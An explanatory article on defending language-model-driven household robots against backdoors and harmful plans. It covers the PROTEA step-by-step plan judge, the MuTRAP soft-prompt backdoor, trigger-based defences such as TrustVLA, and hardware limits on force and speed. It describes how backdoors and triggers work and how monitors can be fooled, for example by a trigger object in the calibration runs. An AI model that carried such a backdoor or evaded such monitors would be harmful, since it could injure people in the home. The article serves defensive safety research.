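A robot that writes out a plan before it moves is easier for a defender to inspect. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian et al., 2026) uses a separate language model to judge the plan. Some of the same researchers also worked on MuTRAP, the attack that hides a backdoor in a planner's soft prompt.

Each step of a harmful plan can look harmless. A robot might pour bleach into a cup, do several unrelated chores, and later use the cup to serve coffee. PROTEA first cuts the description of the room down to the objects the plan involves. The judge then considers one step at a time, with a record of the earlier steps. If the step seems safe, the language model updates the description, for example to show that the cup now contains bleach. If the step seems harmful, the robot stops.

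Altaweel and colleagues built a test set from 750 household plans by inserting harmful behaviour, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. They measured precision, the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall, the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged. The table compares PROTEA with showing the judge the whole plan and room at once.

| Judge | Precision: whole plan / PROTEA | Recall: whole plan / PROTEA |
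|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% / 81% | 94% / 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% / 75% | 86% / 86% |
| Grok-3-mini | 93% / 69% | 96% / 95% |

With these three judges, PROTEA did worse than the simpler method of showing the model everything at once. Judging one step at a time led them to flag too many actions, such as approaching a bin or throwing away clean towels. PROTEA did help three other models, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Phi-4, which had missed between 21% and 49% of the harmful plans with the simpler method. All six judges date from 2025 or earlier, so a current model might do better with either method.

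Harmful plans would be much rarer in an ordinary home than in the test set, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. The judge also needs an accurate description of the room, and the user has to trust the judge. However, the method does not depend on what caused the harmful plan, so a word trigger gives the attacker no special advantage.

PROTEA cannot protect a VLA that turns images directly into movements, because there is no written plan to check. Even when a robot uses a planner, PROTEA would miss a backdoor in the model that carries out the approved steps.

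### What each defence requires

The table compares the defences on what the user has to supply and whether they could stop a word trigger.

| Defence | Clean data | Knowledge of the trigger | Word triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT's purification | Matching runs with and without the trigger | The user must have the trigger | Tested only together with a visual mark |
| Bera | Successful clean episodes | It must be in a limited part of the image | No |
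| TrustVLA | A small set of clean runs | It must be in a small region of the image | No |
| TMT's detector | Trigger-free runs, and an earlier incident for unfamiliar tasks | None | Tested only together with a visual mark |
| Language model that screens instructions | None | It must be in the text | Partly |
| PROTEA | None, but an accurate description of the room | None | Yes, if the harm appears in a written plan |

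Bera, TrustVLA and TMT all use the model's internal representations. Anyone running an open model can access these, but the buyer of a closed robot usually cannot, so open weights help defenders as well as attackers.

The clean data the monitor needs can also be harder to get than it seems. If the trigger is an ordinary mug that appears in the user's calibration runs, the monitor may learn to treat the backdoor's effects as normal. Failed runs are therefore worth checking closely before they are added to the clean set.

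Refusal demonstrations do not fill the gap, because a backdoor can attach a harmful action to a harmless instruction.

### Limits on force, speed and workspace

A controller between the model and the motors can block any command that exceeds physical limits, whether the cause is a backdoor, a software flaw, a careless demonstration or a mistake.

A speed limit reduces the energy of a collision, which is

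$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2$$

for a moving mass *m* at speed *v*. Cutting the speed from 1 metre per second to 0.25 reduces the energy to one-sixteenth. Slower movement also gives a monitor more time. With a three-second delay before the alarm, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second can travel 75 centimetres, and one moving at 0.05 metres per second can travel only 15.

A force limit caps how hard the robot can press on a hand or squeeze an object. A workspace limit can keep the arm away from a person's chair or the space above a stove. Keeping the arm away from the stove would stop the robot from putting a power bank on it, whichever instruction or trigger prompted the action.

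The limits should be enforced by separate hardware that the model's computer cannot reconfigure. Otherwise, an attacker who exploits a flaw like the one in LeRobot could change the limits before moving the arm. The controller should usually respond to a forbidden command by stopping the robot, but cutting power to a gripper could make it drop whatever it holds.

Limits on force, speed and working area make violent movements less likely to injure someone, but many kinds of harm need little force or speed. A knife can cut at low pressure, and a robot can slowly pour detergent into a coffee machine without leaving its permitted area. Only a check on the task itself, or a person watching, could catch the robot pouring detergent.
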